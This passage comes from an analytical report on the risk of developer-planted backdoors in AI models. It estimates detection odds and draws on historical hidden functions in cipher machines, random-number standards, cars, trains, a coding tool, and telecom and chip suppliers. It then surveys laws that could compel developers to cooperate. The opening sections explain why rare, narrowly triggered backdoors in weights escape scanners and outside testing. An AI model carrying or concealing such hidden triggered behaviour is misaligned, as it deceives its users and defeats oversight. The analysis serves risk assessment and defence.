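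The value of *d* is itself a product of three probabilities, because three things must happen before the public hears of a confirmed backdoor. Someone has to activate the backdoor or detect it with a scanner, then recognise it as more than an ordinary fault, and show that the developer planted it. If each step had an even chance of success, *d* would be 12.5%.

The tests of DeepSeek and Qwen provide some evidence about these steps. CrowdStrike measured a change of eight percentage points in the security of code, and Cohere noticed behaviour that occurred less than once in 100,000 actions. Outsiders can evidently spot faint or rare behaviour, at least when it appears on prompts they happen to use. They would probably have found a crude backdoor that often activated by accident, but neither test would have found one triggered only by a folder path on a single company's machines. Nobody could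 complete the last step, establishing why the model behaved as it did, so even if one of the tests had found a real backdoor, it might not count as a confirmed case.

Crude and careful backdoors are therefore better treated separately. Suppose that the 5% consists of 2.5% for a crude backdoor, which searches would catch 80% of the time, and 2.5% for a careful one, which they would catch 10% of the time. After a search that confirms no backdoor, the total falls to about 2.8%, and careful backdoors make up about four fifths of that. Further tests of the same kind would reduce the total only slowly, because they mostly detect crude backdoors, which the first search has already made unlikely.

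The clean record is also less informative for some developers than for others. Much of the public suspicion has fallen on Chinese models, which American security firms, Western competitors and the US government all have reasons to search for faults. Fewer people have searched American models for backdoors on behalf of foreign customers, and outsiders can't run a scanner such as Microsoft's when the provider keeps the weights. Because *d* is lower for American models, a government in Europe or Asia can take less comfort from the fact that nobody has found a backdoor in one, though a lower *d* doesn't make a backdoor more likely to exist.

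## When established suppliers hid functions in other products

Nobody has confirmed a developer backdoor in an AI model, but established suppliers of other products have hidden functions from their customers, in one case for decades. Some did it for intelligence agencies and others for commercial reasons. These cases are the best available evidence for testing the claim that a reputable company would never take such a risk.

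### Crypto AG's cipher machines

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. More than 120 governments bought them, partly because Switzerland was neutral. The customers included South American military dictatorships that worked together in the 1970s to hunt down their opponents, in what they called Operation Condor. These dictatorships didn't know that the CIA owned Crypto AG, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020).

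Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the secret purchase of Crypto AG to 12 June 1970, when the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each took half the shares. The CIA became sole owner in June 1994. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had already been cooperating for years under what the National Security Archive describes as a handshake deal with the American codebreaker William Friedman. Hagelin therefore made the original decision to cooperate, before the agencies owned the company and could decide for it.

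The agencies hid both their ownership and the weakness of the ciphers. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped design encryption methods that looked sound but that it could break much faster, sometimes in seconds instead of months. According to the report, the machines did not send out their keys or contain a crude secret entrance. Few employees knew of the agencies' role. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed an engineer who had repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

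The CIA owned the company until 2018, despite several public warnings. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. Several countries then suspended their contracts, but Iran soon started buying again. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. The full story emerged only in February 2020, when a leak gave reporters a 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officers. According to DW, the reporters were from the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television.

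By then the CIA had sold the business, so the owners responsible lost very little. The Swedish entrepreneur who had bought the international part said he had known nothing about the operation, but his firm lost its Swiss export licences.

The CIA has not officially admitted any of this. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, lists a reply in which the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had relevant documents. But a Swiss parliamentary inquiry supports the main claims. According to SecurityWeek, the inquiry found that Crypto AG exported "vulnerable" machines for years and that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. The ownership and the rigging are therefore well documented. It is less clear how much American officials learned about the Condor governments' crimes from their messages.

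### Dual_EC_DRBG, RSA and Juniper

Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved a method of generating them called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times, which is easy to do but infeasible to reverse.

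The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it computes a new secret number *s′* and an output *r*, where x( ) takes a point's horizontal coordinate:

- *s′* = x(*sP*)
- *r* = x(*s′Q*)

Suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. An eavesdropper who sees *r* can work out the point *s′Q*, and multiplying it by *d* gives:

- *d*(*s′Q*) = *s′*(*dQ*) = *s′P*

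The horizontal coordinate of *s′P* is the generator's next secret number, so the eavesdropper can predict everything it produces from then on. The standard discards 16 bits of each output, but the eavesdropper can recover them by trying at most 65,536 possibilities. Only someone who knows *d* can exploit this weakness.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007. They showed that such a *d* must exist, but not that anybody knew it. In 2013 newspapers published documents about a secret programme to weaken encryption standards, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The New York Times connected the programme to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. The mathematical weakness and the NSA's part in the standard are documented. Many people infer that the NSA holds *d*, but nobody has proved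 it by publishing the number.

RSA, an American security company, made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in its BSAFE software toolkit in 2004. RSA told customers to stop using the generator in September 2013, six years after the Microsoft researchers' warning. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied intending to weaken its products. Its management chose the default, but whether it understood the NSA's reasons remains disputed. Several speakers boycotted RSA's 2014 conference, but the company stayed in business.

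Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, added the generator to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008 with its own *Q*. A second generator was supposed to scramble the output, but a programming error skipped that step and exposed the raw numbers. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced its *Q*. Whoever chose the new *Q* could presumably decrypt traffic that customers thought was private. Juniper found the change while reviewing its own code and announced it in December 2015. Outside researchers then compared software versions to work out what the change did.

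Nobody has shown that Juniper meant to install a backdoor. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the company had added the generator at the Pentagon's urging, and that the intruders were linked to the Chinese government, but both claims remain allegations. Juniper stayed in business, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought it in 2025 for about $14 billion.

In the RSA and Crypto AG cases, American agencies reportedly obtained cooperation through payment, ownership and personal ties. A government that cannot legally compel a supplier may therefore still find one that is willing to cooperate.

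### Volkswagen's emissions software and Newag's trains

Volkswagen hid a function in its cars without any state's help. About 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise a laboratory emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

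According to Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea in the United States, the decision to cheat dates to 2006, when supervisors realised that their new engine could not meet American emissions limits and still attract buyers. Courts have spent years examining how much senior executives knew. The cheating began with the 2009 models and lasted until September 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads. After they published their results in 2014, American regulators questioned Volkswagen until it confessed. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion, and several employees went to prison. Even so, Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016.

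This resembles a backdoor in reverse, because the software behaved well only under one narrow condition, the test. That made it easy to catch once someone measured a car in normal use.

The case of Newag, a Polish train manufacturer, is disputed. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, serviced some Newag trains for a regional railway, and the trains then would not move. SPS hired three members of a hacking group, Dragon Sector, who copied and analysed the software in the trains' computers. They reported finding code that disabled a train after it had stood for days at the coordinates of workshops run by Newag's competitors. Another train was set to report a compressor fault after a certain date. The hackers also found a sequence of buttons in the driver's cab that unlocked some trains.

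If the hackers are right, someone at Newag decided to steer repair work towards the manufacturer. Newag denies installing the locks, has suggested that somebody else tampered with the software, and has sued both the hackers and SPS. The analysis is better evidence that the locks exist than of who added them. The hackers went public in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first unexplained breakdowns. Newag has faced official investigations since then but has continued to win orders.

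### Claude Code's hidden markers

In 2026 Anthropic hid a function in the software of its coding agent, Claude Code, though not in a model's weights. Users install the Claude Code program on their own machines, and it sends their requests over the network to a Claude model. For about three months, the program secretly marked certain requests that seemed to come from China or from Chinese companies.

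A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the code first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. A developer who goes by Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, printed the relevant functions from his own copy. They work in four steps:

1. The program checks whether the user has set a custom address for requests, as people do when they go through a reseller or a company gateway. If the user hasn't, or if the address is Anthropic's own, it adds no marker.
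2. It checks whether the machine's clock is set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone.
3. It compares the custom address with a list of Chinese companies, resellers and gateways, and with 11 keywords for Chinese AI developers, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu".
4. It records the results in the line of the system prompt that gives the date. A Chinese time zone changes the hyphens in the date to slashes, and the address determines which of four nearly identical apostrophes appears in "Today's".

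With two date formats and four apostrophes, the marker had eight possible combinations, enough for only three yes-or-no answers per request. But the printed code also adds the user's email address to the same material in plain text when the program has it, so Anthropic could presumably connect a marker with a person.

Anthropic concealed the check. The program stored its lists in scrambled form, and The Decoder reports that the release notes for version 2.1.91, which introduced the check on 2 April, did not mention it.

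Anthropic confirmed the main facts. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the feature "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. He said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the feature. The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) reports that Anthropic approved the removal on 1 July, the day after the exposure. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not published a detailed account by 7 July.

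The motive Shihipar gave is credible. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, and Alibaba denied it. Malwarebytes suggests that the experiment may have been a response to American restrictions on foreign access imposed on 12 June, but the code was already in use by then.

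The Chinese government calls the feature a backdoor. On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a "severe threat" and said the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. It told users to uninstall or update versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Anthropic called the feature an anti-abuse measure. According to The News' *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the company said the feature checked the time zone and whether requests passed through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a known problematic entity. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the company also said people in China were never authorised to use the product.

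That reply explains why Anthropic wanted to identify these users, but not why it hid the check from everyone who installed the program. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that a company that only wanted to prevent abuse could have told its users. It also quotes the Washington Post, which wrote that Anthropic had "quietly deployed software to spy on China-based customers".

The published code shows that Anthropic deliberately and covertly identified users, but it shows nothing that would let the company take over a machine. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) found no public independent audit showing that the mechanism allowed remote control or the theft of source code. Thereallo strongly criticised the secrecy but wrote that the feature was not malicious. Like a backdoor, the feature had a hidden condition and a hidden effect,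 but the condition was in ordinary program code that a user could read.

Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code starting 10 July and recommended its own tool, Qoder. Anthropic doesn't sell to China, so it probably lost little revenue there. The damage to trust may be greater, since Thereallo argues that the hidden marker makes the company's other privacy claims harder to believe.

Anthropic had faced a milder complaint in June about how it ran a model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic's Fable 5 service switched some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, so the function wasn't fully secret. The company later apologised and promised to show users each switch.

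### Huawei and Nvidia

Years of suspicion have not always produced proof. Britain has examined the products of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, perhaps more thoroughly than any government has publicly examined those of another foreign supplier. A Huawei-funded centre has studied the company's equipment and source code since 2010, and an oversight board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has supervised the work since 2014.

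The board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four versions. The security centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but poor engineering still leaves weaknesses that an attacker could use.

The board also reported that the examiners struggled to confirm that the code they reviewed matched the software running in British networks. Translating the same source code into a working program should give the same result each time, but Huawei's process didn't do so reliably. Even years of access to the source code therefore gave only limited assurance. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, mainly because new American sanctions threatened the company's supply of chips, not because anyone had announced finding a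 backdoor.

China has made similar accusations against an American supplier. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. American legislators had proposed requiring chips to report their location, which gave China a reason to ask, but the regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 did so. Colville writes in *_China_Chatbot_26* that foreign media exaggerated what followed by treating a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" as an official rebuke from the People's Daily.

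Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, remote off switches or spyware, and argued that such features would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Either an honest or a dishonest company would be expected to issue such a denial, and the same is true of Huawei's. The British examination is more informative because outsiders with unusual access spent years looking and reported their results. Nobody has published a comparable examination of Nvidia's chips.

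### From other products to model weights

The confirmed cases show that a good reputation doesn't reliably prevent a supplier from hiding something. They can't show how often suppliers do it, because only cases that came to light can appear on the list. If *N* suppliers had the opportunity, a share *r* of them hid something, and the public learns of a hidden function with probability *d*, the expected number of known cases is:

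- *K* = *N* × *r* × *d*

Suppose there were five known cases among 1,000 suppliers. If half of all hidden functions come to light, about 1% of the suppliers hid something. If only one in twenty comes to light, about 10% did. Nobody knows what share of hidden functions is discovered or has a sensible count of suppliers, so the known cases can't be used to estimate the share of AI developers that hide functions. They also can't be used to estimate the typical lifetime of a hidden function, because they exclude any that are still secret.

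Model weights also differ from each of these products in ways that affect how long a secret would last.

| Product | How model weights differ |
|---|---|
| Crypto AG's machines | The company could sell weaker machines to some governments than to others, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file. |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Mathematicians could find the weakness in a short public formula. Weights offer no such formula, but a simple trigger gives access to anyone who discovers it, while the generator's weakness helps only someone who knows *d*. |
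| Volkswagen's cars | The software cheated on almost every journey. Testing a model in normal use would miss a trigger that almost nobody encounters. |
| Newag's trains | The hackers could read map coordinates in the program. A model may respond to a place without storing its name or coordinates anywhere in readable form. |
| Claude Code | Anthropic could remove the marking code in an update, but a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. |
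| Huawei's equipment | Examiners had source code to compare with the finished product. Most open-weight developers withhold the training data, and repeating the training of a large model would be extremely expensive. |
| Nvidia's chips | A hidden circuit could act whatever software the customer ran. A model can act only through the programs and permissions around it, which the customer can restrict. |

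Most of these differences make a backdoor in weights harder to find than a hidden function in an ordinary program. The identical files are an important exception, because the developer of an open-weight model can't quietly replace other people's copies once people become suspicious.

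## Laws that could force a developer to cooperate

China, the United States, Britain and Australia all have laws that force technology companies to help their security services. China's law is vague and very hard to resist. The British and Australian laws are more explicit about technical changes but give companies some way to object. No government is publicly known to have ordered a developer to train hidden behaviour into an AI model.

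An order to hand over data affects only people who use a developer's own servers. To affect customers who run the model on their own machines, a state would have to make the developer change how the model is trained. It would also need the developer to stay silent and would want to keep the order out of court.

### China's National Intelligence Law

The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) took effect on 28 June 2017, and China amended it in 2018. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in the translation given in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). They must also protect any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand "needed support, assistance, and cooperation" from them.

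Article 7 creates a general duty, and Article 14 lets an officer turn it into a specific request. Neither mentions software or backdoors. The law doesn't define "intelligence work". Tanner notes that it ties such work to national interests so broad that almost any economic, technological or cultural matter could qualify. Under Article 17, officers may also take over a company's communications equipment and premises and, if necessary, install their own equipment. In principle, an agency could use this power to access a developer's training computers without asking the staff to change anything.

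Anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces a warning or up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Tanner points out that the law doesn't distinguish obstruction from failing to help. Article 27 lets a company report officials who exceed their powers, but Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it. Tanner thought a company might only be able to complain to the agencies themselves.

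Lawyers disagree about who has to obey the law. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those with a duty to help, while the final version lists only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner treats the change as a softening, though he doubts it gives foreign businesses much relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing for a Swedish research institute, thinks legislators chose the general word to include every kind of organisation. In her reading, the law covers a foreign company's Chinese branch but not its parent abroad. A Chinese parent company, however, could instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate.

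China's security laws could affect American developers with staff in China. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government body, warns that these laws may compel Chinese citizens who work there for American firms to assist China's intelligence services. An employee under such pressure could plant a backdoor without the company's knowledge.

### Does the law matter?

Many Western governments and analysts read Article 7 as a duty that no Chinese company can refuse. Tanner saw the law as a move from "defense" to "offense", because earlier security laws mainly required people to help stop foreign spies, while this one requires them to help Chinese spies. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) applies this reading to the developers of Chinese open-weight models. He argues that people who send contracts or code to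 these companies' services are in effect putting those documents in a database that the Chinese government can open.

That argument applies only to hosted services, and Fedasiuk acknowledges that most users of Chinese open-weight models run them on their own machines. He also warns of deliberate backdoors in the weights, but he cites no order to plant one, only evidence that such backdoors are possible and hard to detect.

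Huawei has tried hardest to rebut the broad reading. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to American regulators in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put its main claims to other lawyers:

- Zhong Lun said that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called this "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence agencies.
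- Zhong Lun said that the law protects companies' legitimate interests. Yang found no public example of a company refusing a request from Beijing, except by leaving China. A partner at another Chinese firm told her that the country has no route for such a lawsuit.
- Zhong Lun said that the law doesn't apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and staff abroad. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, called the issue of territory a "red herring", since anyone who refuses the state will suffer for it whatever the law says.
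- Zhong Lun said that officials may demand help only for clear and specific counter-espionage goals. Yang replied that China has used "national security" to justify investigating charity workers and people employed by foreign media.

Huawei also told the British parliament that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed the opinion. Clifford Chance thought the analysis sound, but said it wasn't authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* adds that one of the opinion's two authors belongs to the Communist Party, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment or prison. These facts make the opinion less credible as independent testimony, but they don't show that its legal argument is wrong. Clarke (2019), an American specialist in Chinese law, wrote more than ten pages on the opinion and found it unconvincing. He notes that another American specialist,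 Jacques deLisle, largely supports Huawei's position.

Other critics think the argument over the text matters much less than either side supposes. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have required anyone to gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, the penalties apply only to obstruction, and help must be "in accordance with law", which could include China's privacy law. Daum takes Article 11 as the best guide to what the law means by intelligence. That article concerns foreign-linked activity that endangers China's security, which is narrower than espionage in general. He still thinks a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services.

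Carlsson similarly says that refusing is difficult because of basic power relations and custom, not because of any statute, and that the 2017 law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. Sinopsis likewise describes the law as codifying common practice. In this view, Western warnings cite the law because pointing to a published statute is easier than explaining how the Party exercises power or revealing classified evidence.

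Huawei's lawyers have a fair point on the narrow legal question, since no article authorises compelled backdoors and China's Cybersecurity Law forbids suppliers to install malicious programs. But this gives a company little protection if it can't get a court to rule in its favour. Tanner and Daum disagree about what Article 7 requires, but both accounts suggest that a Chinese developer would probably comply with a serious demand. If Daum and Carlsson are right, that was also true before the National Intelligence Law was passed in 2017 and would remain true if China repealed it.

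### China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities

China has a clearer rule about flaws that companies find in their own products. Three agencies issued the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2021, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). Digital Policy Alert lists them as in force since that September.

A supplier that learns of a vulnerability must check it and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The law firm Garrigues explains that the supplier must also fix the flaw and, if the fault lies in another supplier's component, tell that supplier immediately. The report must include the product's name and version, the technical details and the likely harm. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says that the ministry then passes the information from its database to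 other state bodies.

Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* reports Cary and Del Rosso's finding that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, gains access to these reports. Chinese intelligence can therefore learn of a flaw before customers have installed a fix. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, goes further in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), saying that the ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. It also says that companies must report flaws to the state before telling the vendors who could fix them. Garrigues' summary doesn't support that as a general rule, since it says that suppliers notify the maker of a faulty component at once.

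Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says the rules prohibit disclosure to foreign entities. The ban covers unpublished flaws but exempts disclosure to the maker of the affected product, so a Chinese researcher can still warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows. At least some foreign companies in China also comply with the reporting duty, according to Cary and Del Rosso. One such company told them it had since received far fewer reports of flaws from China.

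The government has punished a leading AI developer's parent company under this system. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that much of the internet used, and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintained Log4j. The ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later, and then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months.

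The rules require a company to report and repair the flaws it finds, not to create any. It is also unclear how they would apply to a model's weights, since nobody can patch a harmful tendency the way programmers patch code. They matter mostly because a state that gets early notice of accidental flaws in the software around a model has less need to order deliberate ones. Other governments also collect such reports. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers report flaws within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them.

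### American powers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. A secret court approves the rules every year, and officials then send directives to companies. A company that receives a directive must provide the information, facilities or assistance the government needs and keep the operation secret.

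The company can ask the same court to change or cancel a directive. One unnamed company did so and won in 2022, because the court decided that the law didn't cover that kind of service provider. An appeals court agreed in 2023. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a service provider to include most businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, and renewed section 702 until April 2026. If section 702 lapses, collection can continue under existing directives until the court's yearly approval runs out.

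Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed how the government had used section 702 to collect data from Google, Microsoft, Apple and others. The law probably also covers foreigners' conversations with a chatbot on an American server. It is less clear whether the "assistance" it requires could include changing a product. US intelligence officials told Senator Ron Wyden in 2017 that the government had never asked the court to force a company to alter its encryption under section 702. A company could still have agreed to a change without a court fight. The government can demand little under section 702 from a developer that only publishes weights.

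The best-known attempt to make an American company change its software relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to exercise their authority. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple would have had to write a special version of its operating system that let the FBI try passcodes by computer without long delays and without the phone erasing its data.

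Apple refused, arguing that the order was an unreasonable burden and that forcing it to write code violated its right to free speech. In late March the FBI announced that it had found another way into the phone, and the government dropped the request, so no higher court decided the question. During the dispute, another magistrate judge, in New York, refused a similar request in a drugs case.

A backdoor in a widely used model would be a much bigger demand than the California order, which concerned one phone in one investigation. Apple could have written the software to run only on that phone. The order was also public from the first day, which allowed Apple to fight it with the support of other technology companies. Judges can seal such orders, but the All Writs Act doesn't automatically bar the company from disclosing them.

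The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts that serve national defence and to fulfil them before other work. The first Trump administration used it to obtain ventilators in 2020. The Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

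Whether the act could force a developer to retrain a model is disputed. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that it doesn't supply the altered model. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic during a dispute over military uses of its models, but it did so openly, and a company can challenge an order in federal court. The act is also poorly suited to creating a secret backdoor. A government that orders a model for its own use knows what it ordered, and it would need another power to put hidden behaviour into the models everyone else receives.

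### British notices and the dispute with Apple

British law gives ministers a more explicit power to order technical changes. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can serve a technical capability notice on a company, which then has to build and maintain the ability to carry out future warrants. Those warrants can authorise hacking into devices as well as intercepting messages. The notice can also require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself.

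A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve the notice. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. It can ask the minister for a review, in which a technical board and a judicial commissioner give advice. Under 2024 amendments, the company can't reduce the authorities' existing access during the review.

In January 2025 the government reportedly served such a notice on Apple, seeking access to cloud backups encrypted so that even Apple couldn't read them. The demand covered users worldwide. The Washington Post revealed it on 7 February, and two weeks later Apple stopped offering that encryption to new users in Britain. Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

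The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October, however, the Financial Times reported that ministers had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users. The dispute is strong evidence that a democratic government will secretly order a famous company to weaken the security of a product used worldwide. It also shows that a foreign company can have enough bargaining power to withdraw the feature instead.

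The act applies to telecommunications operators, a term broad enough to include many online services. A hosted chatbot or agent might qualify, but it would be harder to argue that a company that only publishes weights does, and no court has considered either case. Britain's earlier powers were even looser, as section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let ministers give telecoms companies secret directions on national security grounds. From 2001, one intelligence agency used these directions to collect records of communications in bulk, which the government didn't admit until November 2015.

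### Australia's bar on systemic weaknesses

Australia's assistance law of 2018 covers companies that develop or update software for online services, so it probably extends to more AI developers than the British act. It creates three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks a company to help voluntarily and protects it from civil lawsuits if it does.
- A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help that it is already able to give.
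- A technical capability notice compels a company to build a new capability, and needs the approval of two ministers.

The help can include installing software or modifying a service. Anyone who reveals a request or notice without permission can face five years in prison, though companies may publish general statistics. A company that receives a capability notice can ask a technical expert and a former judge to assess it, and can also go to court.

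No request or notice may make a company build a "systemic weakness" into electronic protection such as encryption or authentication. The law defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person.

That bar would probably rule out many backdoors in open-weight models, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same altered file. The government could still argue that a trigger limited to one suspect makes the weakness selective, or that a model which writes insecure programs doesn't weaken the electronic protection of any existing product. The exception is easier to use with a hosted model, since the provider could give one suspect a different version. No court has ruled on any of this. The official who reviews Australia's security laws said that agencies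 had used only voluntary requests by mid-2020.

### From "could be compelled" to "has been compelled"

A law that could force a Chinese developer to cooperate does not show that its models are compromised. Legal duties mainly affect whether a company would comply with a request. An agency would also have to want a backdoor in that particular model and choose this method over simply demanding data. The content rules already give good reason to expect Chinese developers to comply, so the National Intelligence Law adds less to the case than its prominence suggests.

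The debate over Huawei often skipped the same steps. A 2012 US congressional inquiry concluded that Chinese law would probably oblige the company to help the state, but it didn't find that a breach had taken place. An 18-month White House investigation also found no evidence that Huawei had spied for China, according to Techdirt's *US Takes Baby Steps Toward Providing Actual Public Evidence Of Huawei Spying* (2020). In February 2020, American officials claimed that Huawei could secretly reach mobile networks through access points meant for the police. Huawei denied this, and the officials didn't publish their evidence. Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, still had reason to reject the company's assurances about Chinese law, because the law is too ambiguous to support a firm promise in either direction.

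Secrecy rules limit how much one can conclude from the absence of a known order. The British notice to Apple became public within weeks, while Section 702 collection from American companies stayed secret for about five years and the British bulk collection for about fourteen. Suppose that a secret order has the same probability *q* of coming to light each year. The probability that it is still secret after *t* years is:

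- P(still secret) = (1 − *q*)^*t*

If a secret order has a 5% chance of becoming public each year, it has an 86% chance of still being secret after three years. If the yearly chance is 30%, that falls to 34%. Developers have been releasing capable open-weight models for only a few years, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such orders exist, unless they leak quickly.

### Cooperation without an order

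A government doesn't need a law to get help from a willing company. After the attacks of September 2001, large American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency collect communications without the court orders the law normally required. Qwest, a smaller company, reportedly refused. In 2008 Congress gave the companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits, in the same act that created section 702. Crypto AG's founder also agreed to help American intelligence, long before the CIA bought his company.

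Chinese law also encourages voluntary cooperation. The National Intelligence Law lets agencies form cooperative relationships with companies and individuals, and provides rewards for major contributions and compensation for losses. The Party can also apply pressure informally. A text published by the USC US-China Institute argues that firms such as Huawei are subject to a pervasive system of Party control that goes well beyond the Party cells in their workforce. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* states that only the Party's senior leadership and core institutions are clearly above the intelligence services' authority.

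Legal safeguards help only a company that wants to refuse. Apple could publicly refuse the FBI and wait for a judge to rule, while a Chinese company would have no comparable court to turn to. But an American or British company whose leaders agreed to a secret request would never use those safeguards, and its customers would be no more likely than Alibaba's to learn about the request.

The table compares the laws as they might apply to a developer.

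| Law | Can it force a change to a product? | Must the company keep silent? | Can the company contest it? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | Unclear, since "assistance" has no definition | Yes | It can report abuses, but has no clear way to suspend a demand or sue | No public case of a forced backdoor |
| China: vulnerability rules of 2021 | Only to repair flaws | Partly, since it can't share unpublished flaws with most foreigners | No public challenge | Ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud in 2021 |
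| United States: FISA section 702 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, in a secret court | Large-scale collection of data; no public case of a forced change |
| United States: All Writs Act | Possibly, in a particular case | Only if a judge seals the order | Yes, in the ordinary courts | Order to Apple in 2016, which the government dropped |
| United States: Defense Production Act | Disputed | Not automatically | Yes, in federal court | Ventilators, reports on AI training, and a threat against Anthropic |
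| United Kingdom: technical capability notices | Yes, including removal of a company's own encryption | Yes | Yes, by review and at a tribunal | Reported notices to Apple in 2025 |
| Australia: assistance law of 2018 | Yes, but not to create a systemic weakness | Yes, apart from general statistics | Yes, by expert assessment of a capability notice and in court | Only voluntary requests by mid-2020 |

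## Whether a developer or a state would gain from it

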